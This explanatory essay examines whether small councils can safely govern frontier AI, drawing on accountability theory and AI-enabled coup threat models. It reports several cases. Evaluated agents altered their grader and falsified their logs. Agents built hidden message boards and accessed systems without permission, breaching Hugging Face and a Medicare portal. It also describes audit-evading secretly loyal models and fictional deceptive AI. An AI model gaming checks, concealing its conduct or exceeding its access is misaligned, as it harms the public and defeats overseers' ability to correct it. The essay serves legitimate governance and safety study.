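# Whether small councils can safely control frontier AI, and what checks they would need

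## What is decided about frontier AI, who decides it, and what accountability means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do most of that work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Small groups inside these companies, together with a few government officials, decide what happens to the systems. Whether they can hold that power safely depends partly on what they decide and on whom, if anyone, they have to answer to.

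### The technology in brief

A frontier system is a model, which is a very large set of numbers called weights. A company adjusts the weights in a long computation, called a training run, until the model can write, program and carry out tasks. The first stage of training is called pretraining. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so companies guard them against theft. Many models now work as agents, which take a long series of steps on a computer without a person directing each one.

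Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the aims its developers intend. It is hard to measure, because a model that behaves well under test may be pursuing something else. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes a 2023 plan by the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger to create this problem deliberately. He would give a version of the company's model Claude a public goal, to answer helpfully, and a private one, to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He wanted to know whether the usual training method, in which people's ratings of answers steer the model, would remove the private goal. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 agents under evaluation at OpenAI altered the scorer that graded them and falsified their own activity logs. Concealing their conduct during a test does not show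 that the agents had a lasting hidden aim, but it makes one harder to rule out.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own AI system inside the company, before or without public release. Outsiders ordinarily have no way of noticing it, as they would a release. It matters most when the system is used for automated AI research, in which AI systems help produce their successors. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. ABC News reports that METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that METR's researchers believed help from AI was much of the reason. METR worked from internal data and staff interviews at Anthropic's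 invitation, so its estimate is better evidence than the company's own word, but nobody without the same invitation can repeat it.

### The decisions, and the people who take them

Five decisions matter most.

- Whether to start, delay or stop a training run. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* the company states that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had put off pretraining its next model from November to January.
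- Whether to use a model internally, and for what. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before it uses newly trained AI to research future models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.
- Whether to release it. OpenAI halted the rollout of its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its own researchers voiced safety concerns, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* recounts.
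- Who gets access to dangerous capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in other people's software. A developer can withhold these from everyone, filter them out of the public version, or open them to chosen customers.
- Whom the model obeys. The developer settles whose instructions prevail when they conflict, and what the model must refuse whoever asks.

The last of these is more than a technical matter, because even a perfectly obedient model is only as safe as whoever gives it orders. Microsoft AI published a draft code of conduct in September 2026 under which its models must never resist correction or shutdown. Rosenbacke and colleagues call that the right rule for the machine but add that it leaves open who has the power to correct it or shut it down.

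A formal vote on any of the five does not capture everything either. The same paper argues that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and that earlier ones, such as which training environments to filter, which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor, can make it inevitable. A group that votes only on the release may be voting on a question its staff have already settled.

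Here, "council" means any group small enough to meet in one room that has the final say over such decisions or can block them. Company boards hold legal authority over the business, as do the trusts that choose board members in some companies. Company safety committees review the evidence on a model, and count as councils only where they can block the model. Government task forces bring together officials under a head of state or a ministry. In the United States, President Trump, who prefers the term "super intelligence" to "AI", has set up a "Super Intelligence Force". Proposed international bodies would include representatives of several countries.

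The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA, does not clearly fit any of these. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies intend to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. Whether it becomes a council in the sense used here depends on whether it can block a member's model or only publish standards.

### What accountability is

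*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article by Mark Bovens about the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is the person or body whose conduct is in question, and the forum is the person or body the actor must answer to, such as a minister, a parliament, a court or an auditor. Bovens counts seven elements: (1) a relationship between actor and forum in which (2) the actor is obliged (3) to explain and justify (4) its own conduct, (5) the forum can ask questions, (6) the forum can pass judgement, and (7) the actor may face consequences. This definition is more exact than everyday usage, in which "accountable" is often a compliment for an organisation that seems open and responsible.

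The seventh condition, that the actor may face consequences, is contested. Some scholars hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens disagrees, arguing that the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from merely volunteering information. He requires only that consequences be possible, and he counts fines, forced resignations, ruined reputations and vetoes among them. The forum need not impose them itself. In many countries, an ombudsman can expose a failing but not punish it, but parliament can then put pressure on the minister. For frontier AI, the stricter reading is more useful because the companies already publish many explanations, and the dispute is over what happens when an explanation is bad.

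Transparency is different from accountability. A company trust could post its evidence, minutes and votes online the same evening and still be unaccountable if nobody could summon its members, press them on a weak answer, overrule them or remove them. A bank works largely in private but is accountable to a supervisor, who reads files the public never sees and can go from sending a letter to issuing an order to withdrawing the bank's licence. For "possible consequences" to be real in practice, the supervisor must also be willing to use its powers. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that the Swiss supervisor FINMA had broad powers and had expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

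Legitimacy concerns whether a body has the right to decide. Bovens argues that accountability can strengthen legitimacy because people accept authority more readily when they can question it, but a body can have one without the other. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, complains that nobody elected OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to choose how much risk the world should bear, and that nobody in the federal government seems willing to stop him. An election would resolve the first complaint, which is about legitimacy, but might not resolve the second, which is about accountability, if the winner then faced no questions until the next vote.

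Good intentions are no substitute for accountability either. OpenAI describes its September pause as having come "at a real competitive cost", and Amodei calls his company's six-week delay substantial. Even if both are sincere, they can still be wrong, and their sincerity doesn't help outsiders find out. Amodei seems to accept this. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

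Of the concepts close to accountability, control causes the most confusion in this field, because "loss of control" usually refers to losing control of AI systems. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A council could have that control over its model without being accountable to anyone, or it could answer to a parliament every week and still lose control of the model. In Bovens's terms, accountability is one form of control, alongside orders, budgets and laws.

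One difficulty in applying Bovens's account to AI is that accountability works mainly after the fact. It shapes conduct beforehand only if the actor expects to face questions later, and that expectation gives little protection when the harm cannot be undone. For example, a company cannot retrieve model weights that thieves have copied. Decisions that risk such harm require someone with stop authority, meaning the recognised power to halt a training run, an internal use or a release, rather than just advise against it. Bovens's definition allows for this, since he counts a veto among the possible consequences, but most of his examples are of officials explaining themselves after the damage is done.

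### Three ways to be unaccountable

*An Interactionist View of Accountability* divides accountability into three steps: an actor explains its conduct, a forum questions and judges it, and the actor may face consequences. A council can avoid accountability at any of these steps.

Outsiders may be unable to check whether an AI company has carried out a decision. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on a personal blog, asks how anyone outside Anthropic could tell that its training delay had happened, since no outsider saw the original November date and none will see the day pretraining starts. The post also notes that Anthropic's share prospectus, filed in October, had already disclosed to investors a delay of more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The company made much the same claim to the public, but only investors had legal protection.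 That protection covers only false statements and gives investors no say over whether the delay was long enough to make the model safe.

Accountability is incomplete when people outside a council know what it did but have no standing to demand its reasons or judge them inadequate. Amodei has said that the delay will run past January if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress on safety, and Anthropic decides what counts as satisfactory. Journalists can ask about that decision, and Bovens treats the media as an informal forum, so the gap is not total. But reporters have no right to the test results, and the company can decline to be interviewed.

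Outsiders may know what a council has done and judge it, but be unable to impose anything, so the council carries on. Rosenbacke and colleagues think most frontier companies are in this position, because independent evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything. The voluntary accord that AI executives signed at the White House in September 2026 does not change that. It leaves audits to the companies' own boards and, as Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, names no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. Austin makes a similar objection to SAFA. Its founders say they modelled it on FINRA, the American securities industry's self-regulator, but SAFA would have no equivalent of the government commission that oversees FINRA.

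Even a forum with real powers has to know whom to use them on. This is difficult when so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell who is responsible, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. One answer is to hold every member liable for what the group did. Bovens finds this unjust in large organisations but workable in small collegiate bodies such as cabinets, and a council is such a body. Rosenbacke and colleagues instead want a single named owner for each decision, so that responsibility is not spread across a committee. However, shared liability punishes members who voted against the decision, and a single owner lets the other members vote carelessly. Recording members' votes and reasons would ease both problems, but it might deter junior staff from objecting. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore show the names of challengers to the supervisor but leave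 them out of the public summary.

### A case with five people

Suppose five people have the final say over training runs at a frontier AI company. Partway through a run, the team monitoring the model brings them a worrying result. The model does what its developers intend in most tests, but in a few, where it appears not to recognise that it is being tested, it pursues a different goal and leaves this out of its report. The team cannot tell whether the model is concealing its aims or the tests are faulty, and needs several more weeks to find out.

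The five believe that a rival is about three months behind. They do not know how careful the rival is, or whether it has seen the same thing in its own model and carried on. OpenAI says it is in a similar position, making consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other companies apply comparable standards.

Publishing the evidence would bring in outside experts who might settle the question sooner. It would also help thieves, because the test records show how the model works and where the company's defences are weak. Theft is a plausible worry. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* says it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights from American companies, though this is a commentator's judgement, not a documented finding.

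If the five stop and the tests were faulty, they may have given up the lead for nothing, perhaps to a company that would not have stopped. If they continue and the model is concealing its aims, they will finish building it, and before any customer sees it, their own researchers will probably use it to help build its successor. They could pause for two weeks, or continue with the model cut off from other systems. They could also show the evidence in confidence to a government agency or even to the rival, if they trusted either one. All five hold shares in the company. In this imagined case, no law requires them to disclose the result, and if they vote to continue, no one outside the company will learn about the vote.

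## How control of advanced AI could let a small group take power

The five people in that example want to decide well but may still get it wrong. People in their position could also use the AI to gain power for themselves that nobody gave them and nobody could later take back. The fact that a few people hold great influence does not prove that this will happen. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone who predicts catastrophe from concentrated power has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

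### The argument

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, offers an explanation of how a small group could use advanced AI to take power. Davidson had previously studied how fast AI might improve, according to AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). The paper's argument is roughly as follows.

1. Nobody rules alone. A ruler, or someone trying to become one, needs soldiers, police, officials and technicians to carry out orders.
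2. Those people can refuse, resign, leak or drag their feet, and if enough of them do so the ruler fails.
3. AI systems may become able to do these people's work, and a leader could then replace them.
4. The AI systems will do what the people who control them want.
5. Therefore, whoever controls such systems escapes a check that no constitution had to write down.

The first two premises rest on history. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, but the special forces they were counting on to storm the Russian parliament did not attack, and the coup collapsed within three days. Constitutions set out who may give orders, but they cover much less of what happens when thousands of people refuse to follow them, because until now orders have always gone to humans. Refusal is not a reliable check, since many armies have fired on crowds when told to. But anyone planning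 a coup has to allow for it, and it presumably deters some people from trying.

The third and fourth premises are forecasts. No AI system in 2026 can staff an army or a ministry, and nobody can yet confirm that a model has the aims its developers intended. If the fourth premise is false, the result may be no safer, because a misaligned system could take power for itself. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that someone attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI to seize power and could not easily have humans control it at the same time.

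### Loyal workforces, secret loyalties and exclusive access

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three risk factors, one of which is an AI workforce loyal to a leader. Heads of governments and armed forces could replace staff with AI systems that answer only to them. Each replacement might look like an ordinary saving, and none would amount to a coup on its own, but together they would remove the people who might have objected. Davidson and colleagues want governments to adopt principles for their own use of advanced AI, and to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers so that no single supplier's product runs them all.

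Secret loyalties are another risk factor. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a secret loyalty as a case in which someone intentionally makes a model advance a specific actor's interests without disclosing it. Buyers can take it into account when a model openly favours its maker's products, but an army or ministry could install a secretly loyal system without knowing whose interests it advances. If the system also helps to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. Davidson and his co-authors propose that AI developers audit their systems for secret loyalties and set and enforce rules against misuse.

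The last is exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. Senior people in a company or government could keep for themselves an AI system much better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design, and use it to build up their position until they could take over. They could do this without any announcement by deploying the system internally. The paper proposes sharing frontier systems with several stakeholders and strengthening government oversight of the companies. Ajeya Cotra, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, suggests a stricter rule, under which any model a company uses internally would also have to be for sale to anyone. She adds that a third party would have to verify compliance.

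Cotra's rule conflicts with another safety measure, which is withholding dangerous models from the public. Keeping a model private because it is good at hacking protects the public from criminals, but it also gives the company's staff exclusive access. Selling it to everyone would end that exclusive access but let criminals use it. Sharing it with a limited number of outside organizations is a compromise, though someone has to choose them.

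### What experiments on secret loyalties have found

Secret loyalties are the part of the argument that researchers can already test. *AI Integrity*, from the think tank IAPS, ranks attacks of this kind by sophistication. It considers systematic political bias relatively easy to detect and hidden trigger phrases already feasible, and places sophisticated secret loyalties above both. Forethought also distinguishes between the range of situations that activate a loyalty and the freedom the model then has to choose what to do. A coup would probably need a loyalty that is broad in both respects.

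Existing test models are much narrower. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of an openly available model, Qwen-2.5, to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views favouring that politician. The models did so in about 70% of new conversations with such users, at most 2.5% of conversations with users who did not hold such views, and at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

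The researchers then audited the models without looking at their internal workings. Five standard techniques found nothing when the auditor knew only that models can have secret loyalties, or when the auditor also knew what activated the loyalty. Once the auditor knew which politician to ask about, no technique succeeded in more than 17% of attempts on any model, and several still found nothing.

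Inspecting the training data worked better. A separate AI model read 100 random conversations from each training set and rated how worrying they looked. In the set where only about 3% of the conversations were planted to teach the loyalty, it gave three conversations its highest rating, and one of them was planted. Lamerton and Roger count this as a success, since one hit is enough to start an investigation. But the numbers are very small, and Lamerton and Roger warn that an attacker could craft data to escape the check. The company also holds the training data, so if the suspect runs the company, the auditor has to ask the suspect for access.

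The study shows that a clean result from an outside audit is weak evidence that no loyalty exists. It does not show that a secretly loyal AI could carry out a coup. The test models are small and their behaviour is crude, since they urge a user to act but do not plan anything themselves. Instilling the loyalty also took about 60,000 training examples, while a simple trigger phrase took fewer than 1,000. Methods that look inside a model might catch what outside questioning missed.

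*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a larger set of test models. The researchers built 56 models with hidden behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties, and trained them not to confess when asked. An automated investigator's success varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the model, and models better trained not to confess were harder to audit. An audit that works on an average test model may therefore fail on one whose maker has tried to defeat the audit.

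Evidence from models in public use is thinner. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The description fits Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, which users in July 2025 caught looking up Musk's opinions. xAI said the model had reasoned that it should align itself with what the company or Musk might have said. If so, nobody intended the behaviour, and it was not a secret loyalty in Forethought's sense. But the model still favoured its owner without telling users, who found out because they could see its searches.

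### The Oversight Committee in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed fictional forecast with two endings. In both, a company called OpenBrain builds an AI system, Agent-4, that does AI research better than any human and secretly works against its makers. After an employee leaks the evidence, the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. In the more hopeful ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, a margin that one changed vote would have turned into a tie. Researchers then prove that Agent-4 has been deceiving them and shut it down.

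The committee then becomes much more powerful. The President uses emergency economic powers to shut down five competitors' AI projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's supply from 20% to 50%. The committee now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. It approves every change to the "Spec", the document that sets out the AI's goals and whom it should obey.

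Some council members fantasise about taking over the world. A few of them could make the AI secretly loyal to themselves and wait while everyone else came to depend on it. They could use its political advice to gain power through steps that looked lawful. Elections could continue while the AI faked the results, or swayed public opinion enough that it didn't need to fake them. Eventually these members could command an automated army, and even the supporters who had helped them would become replaceable.

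Nobody tries it, for several reasons. Some members are not that ruthless. Others fear that their allies will lose their nerve or that the AI will betray them, and none wants to deceive the researchers working to keep them all alive. The newer AI systems also reason in plain English, which makes a hidden loyalty harder to disguise. The committee adds formal rules. The full committee must approve any change to the Spec, the AI must not help with unapproved attempts to alter its successors' goals, and all members, their staff and their AI assistants can read the logs of everyone's conversations with the AI.

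These rules protect the members from one another. The shared logs would expose three members plotting against the rest, but they would be little protection if all the members agreed, because only the members' own staff and AI assistants also read them. One of the staff might leak the logs, but no outside body has a right to see them. In Bovens's terms, the members act as one another's forum, but the committee as a whole has no forum. In a passage from the scenario's epilogue that *AI 202X* quotes, the committee itself asks whether there should be safeguards against its becoming too power-hungry.

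The authors do not recommend this arrangement. They wrote the ending as the most likely way for humans to stay in control from that starting point, and they say they disagree with many of the choices in it. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, calls the committee's extreme consolidation of power "less-than-desirable" in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Larsen has since argued for a verified slowdown agreed between the major powers, with companies in several countries advancing over perhaps a decade.

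The fictional committee is most useful for showing which restraints depend on character or luck. The story gives it members who distrust each other just enough to restrain one another. A comment on the AI Futures Project blog asks for a version in which a power struggle breaks out inside the committee. In such a struggle, the faction with the better AI assistants might use the shared logs against its rivals.

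### How large a lead would be needed

Exclusive access to advanced AI is dangerous only if other people's AI is much weaker. Cotra and Amodei both see a gap of only a few months between the top companies. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* also contrasts *AI 2027*, in which a single American company dominates, with the situation at the start of 2026. On present evidence, no company has a large enough lead to make exclusive access dangerous.

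A few months could come to matter more. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that when growth is faster than exponential, a small initial lead grows proportionally larger even if everyone is on the same path. Suppose two companies follow the same curve and one is three months behind. If capability doubles every year, the leader always stays about 19% ahead. Now suppose that capability is proportional to 1/(T − t), where t is the present date and T is the date at which the curve would shoot up to infinity. For a rival that lags by a time d, the leader's advantage is

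leader ÷ rival = 1 + d/(T − t).

With a three-month gap, the leader is 25% more capable than its rival a year before T and four times as capable one month before. No real process reaches infinity, as the formula does at T, so the formula shows only the direction of the effect. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain at one stage makes a year of ordinary progress in its research methods every week, so two months at that pace equals more than eight years of ordinary progress. *AI 2027* also expects diminishing returns and physical limits to slow such a burst, which would give rivals time to catch up.

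How large a lead the group would need is the least certain part of the argument, and it depends on what the group has to overcome. A modest lead might be enough to break into a competitor's computers. Defeating an army would require weapons, and even the best designs would need factories, materials and testing. Cotra thinks it plausible that a company with sole use of vast superintelligent labour could quickly develop weapons that threaten the American military, but she says this depends on how fast AI improves and gives no figure for the lead required.

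### Who could still refuse

Armies can still refuse orders to help seize power while they consist mainly of people. *AI 2027* puts the turning point at when a force of AI-controlled drones and robots becomes stronger than the human military. Building that force would take years of purchases, which legislatures pay for and journalists can count. Their scrutiny could miss a secret loyalty in the software, but it would show how many human soldiers remained.

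Courts and regulators can still stop a company. In 2026, Anthropic took its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 out of service for several weeks to comply with American export controls, as Fortune (2026) reports. Frontier models also run in large data centres, which use a great deal of electricity and which the police can find. Courts and regulators are a much weaker check on a government, because judges rely on officials and police to enforce their rulings, and AI might replace those officials and police.

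Staff have influence as long as the company needs them. In *AI 2027*, an employee's leak exposes Agent-4, and protests by other employees stop the White House from replacing the chief executive. Both are examples of the refusals described in the second premise, and both happen before AI has replaced most of the workforce. Automating AI research weakens this check even if nobody intends it to, because companies save money by cutting expensive staff. A plotter would then need to bribe or threaten fewer people. Companies could instead assign some of their AI labour to auditing and hire more people to supervise it, but only if their leaders choose to.

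Rivals can resist a group's attempt to take power if their AI systems are about as good as the group's. Cotra would like several companies to have similarly capable systems for this reason, but she notes that a tight race leaves less time to make the systems safe, and she doubts that anyone could arrange that balance precisely.

AI systems could also refuse to assist a coup when people no longer can. *AI 2027* argues that if developers can align AI with a particular person, as the plotters would need to do, they can very likely align it with the rule of law. Developers could test military systems to make sure that they would not assist a coup, and train them to stay out of a genuine constitutional dispute. This is the strongest reply to the fourth premise. However, a company that trains a model to refuse can also train it to comply, while a general has no such control over a soldier's conscience.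 The reply therefore works only if no small group can change the training alone. Cotra proposes internal controls that would stop even a chief executive from changing it in secret, with an outsider to check those controls.

### Company leaders and heads of government

A company's leaders control how its AI is trained but have no army or police, so they would probably have to hide any attempt to take power until late. Team members at the AI Futures Project put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming that AI itself does not take over, and higher if they include small groups. They describe these figures as guesses. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* thinks that without secret loyalties a company's chances are so small that even a tenfold increase would not make success likely,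 but has low confidence in this.

A head of government already has an army, a police force and a legal claim to give orders, so may not need an AI with a secret loyalty. A president could insist, as commander-in-chief, that military AI obey presidential orders. If its developers had trained it to follow orders more carefully than the law, it might comply with anything short of a flagrant crime. Kwon and colleagues think that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with overt loyalties. These checks are weaker when the government is the customer and can keep the contract secret. Legal limits on what a government may do with AI therefore matter more in this case than audits of the model.

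Foreign governments are a third possibility. Dave Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, expects several states to have covert insiders at frontier companies by the time AI research is automated. A state that secretly made a widely used American model loyal to itself could gain considerable leverage without the United States noticing. The good character of the company's leaders would not prevent this, and they would be among the victims.

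Open authority over an AI can also turn into secret control. *AI 2027* describes a Spec that tells the AI to obey the chief executive, who then orders it to make the next generation secretly obedient to him too. *AI 2027* suggests this would probably not be illegal. At present, company leaders and government leaders each lack something the other has, and each has reason to watch the other. The Oversight Committee brings them together, combining the company's access to training with the state's command of force.

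## Why secret information makes a small group's mistakes harder to catch

A council can do great harm even if none of its members wants more power. They may be wrong about the model, and if they keep the evidence secret, few other people will know enough to correct them.

### Kokotajlo's argument against secret development

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who leads the AI Futures Project, makes this case in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He thinks there is a good chance that someone will train one before 2030, and expects that, by default, its makers would hide it for some months.

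AI companies already delay announcing new capabilities. Kokotajlo guessed in 2025 that the public typically heard about a frontier capability three to nine months after it first existed. He predicts that the leaders of an AGI project would try to lengthen that delay while they used the system to automate their own research, because they would fear a public backlash, faster competition and being shut down. He compares them to the leaders of the Manhattan Project, who hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding.

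Secrecy reduces the number of people who might find a flaw. A few dozen staff would have to work out whether the system was aligned, and a similarly small group of company leaders and officials would read their reports and choose which concerns to take seriously. The White House might want outside experts, but each one could leak information, so it would bring in few. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, then did calculations and concluded that it would not. Kokotajlo expects arguments with similar stakes inside an AGI project, but based more on speculation and less on calculation.

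He gives an example of how such an argument might go. Someone proposes retraining the system so that researchers can monitor its high-level thoughts. This would take a lot of time and money and produce a less powerful system, and nobody is sure it would work. The group could also reason that the system is probably not thinking anything terrible. Well-meaning people under pressure could easily talk themselves out of the proposal, and nobody outside the group would know about it.

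The argument ends with the leaders believing that a misaligned system is aligned. Kokotajlo points out that some alignment failures lead a system to stop people from noticing and fixing them. Developers can find and fix the others, but once a system is more capable than its overseers and has wide access, a single failure that it actively hides could be catastrophic. Rockets still blow up after detailed simulations, and engineers then correct the simulations and try again. Developers can't learn this way from faults that an AI system hides.

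Kokotajlo calls this the most likely outcome of a secret project, but that is a personal judgement. The rough probabilities in his footnote add up to 95%, and he never defines two of the categories. The earlier steps in the argument need much less support, because developers plainly have reasons to keep secrets, and fewer people looking for a fault are generally less likely to find it.

Telling the government about a secret project might not make its mistakes easier to catch. Kokotajlo suggests that a president who first heard about the project from its leaders, presented as a matter of national security, would regard a later whistleblower as a traitor. The president would also lack the expertise to judge the safety case, which is a developer's written argument that its system is safe. Adding officials to a council in this way gives it more authority but not another source of evidence.

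### Systems that only the company has used

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) is a report by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. It describes internal deployment as a key source of both the benefits and the risks of frontier AI, because companies will use their most advanced systems internally first.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) observes that many companies' safety policies, and past work by outside evaluators including METR, focus on checking a model before its public release. Car and toy manufacturers do the same, which suits products that mainly endanger their buyers. But an AI model can harm people who have never used it, even before its release, for example if thieves take the weights or if an agent breaks into someone else's computers during a test.

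Releasing a model also provides a check that nobody has to design. Many people use the model for different purposes and compare notes, which is how users caught Grok looking up Elon Musk's opinions. When a model is used only inside a company, only the company's staff can catch such behavior.

### Condorcet's jury theorem and the shared briefing

A defender of small councils could reply that several careful people will catch one another's mistakes. The French mathematician Condorcet formalized this idea in 1785 in what is now called his jury theorem, which concerns a group voting by majority on a question with a right answer. If each member is more likely to be right than wrong, and they err independently, the majority is more likely to be right than any one member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each member is more likely to be wrong than right,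 enlarging the group makes the majority less likely to be right.

Suppose that five people vote on a step that is in fact dangerous, and that each wrongly approves it with probability 0.2. The council errs if three, four or five of them approve. If they judge independently, the probability of that is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058.

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of possible sets of three and four wrong members. A majority is therefore wrong 5.8% of the time, compared with 20% for one person deciding alone.

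Now suppose that half the time all five follow the same briefing, which is also wrong with probability 0.2, and that they judge independently the rest of the time. When they follow the briefing they are right or wrong together, so they do no better than one person. The probability of error becomes

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.058 ≈ 0.129.

The shared briefing has more than doubled the council's error rate, to 12.9%, although no member has become less competent. Enlarging the council does little to help:

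| Members | Majority errs if all judge independently | Majority errs if half the time all follow one briefing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 12.9% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 11.0% |
| 51 | less than 0.001% | 10.0% |

The error rates in the right-hand column cannot fall below 10%, because half the time the whole council depends on a briefing that is wrong one time in five. A less accurate briefing raises this minimum. If the briefing is wrong more than about 34% of the time, the council of five errs more often than a single person who ignores the briefing and is wrong 20% of the time. This could happen if the model under discussion has learned to behave well in tests, since its good behaviour in those tests would then be the main evidence in the briefing.

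These numbers are only an illustration, and nobody knows the real error rates. Real councils also talk before they vote, which can expose a bad briefing if one member knows something the others don't, or spread one confident person's mistake. An accurate shared briefing improves everyone's judgement. But if the briefing has a flaw that nobody present can see, a sixth member who reads the same pages adds almost nothing, while a second investigation by people with their own access and methods could add a great deal. For the same reason, requiring consent from several bodies achieves little if they all rely on one company's report.

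The five people in the earlier example were in this position, since everything they knew about the worrying tests came from one monitoring team. Outsiders can also share a source of error with insiders. METR used AI to help analyse records of the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on another company, Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that METR used models similar to those in the attack, and that the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed the AI analysis. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called this analysis "very credulous".

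### Warnings that OpenAI missed

The Hugging Face attack followed about two months of warnings inside OpenAI. In May, an internal team saw an agent using a software storage tool as a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI blocked that access, but Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* reports that agents kept finding other ways out through May and June.

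On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents' heavy use of the storage tool caused an outage, and OpenAI rebuilt the tool. The leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. The rebuild wiped the board, but Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that the agents made a new one within days of the tests restarting.

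Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, reported that an autonomous AI system had attacked it on 11 July. OpenAI did not announce that the system was its own until 21 July, according to *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien. Rosenbacke and colleagues, drawing on a brief by a UN scientific panel, say that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but that its wider significance became clear only with a July audit. Even then OpenAI's understanding was incomplete. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI says it at first treated the attack mainly as a security issue and later came to see that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

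OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Those signals probably look clearer now than they did then, since staff at a large company deal with many alerts that come to nothing. Unlike in the case of five people misled by one briefing, different people at OpenAI held different pieces of the evidence, and nobody put them together in time. Dividing a project into more secret compartments would make it even harder to put the evidence together.

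The episode supports some steps of Kokotajlo's argument better than others. It shows that skilled insiders can watch a model misbehave for weeks without understanding what the behavior means. The published accounts do not show that OpenAI's board considered the May traffic and wrongly judged the model to be aligned. The people who misjudged it were mostly below board level, and they may never have raised the matter with the board.

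### The Medicare breach

Another OpenAI agent, working internally without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was assigned to research medical spending. On 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

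OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after learning of it. The size of the review may explain much of the delay before August, but not the delay after the incident was recorded.

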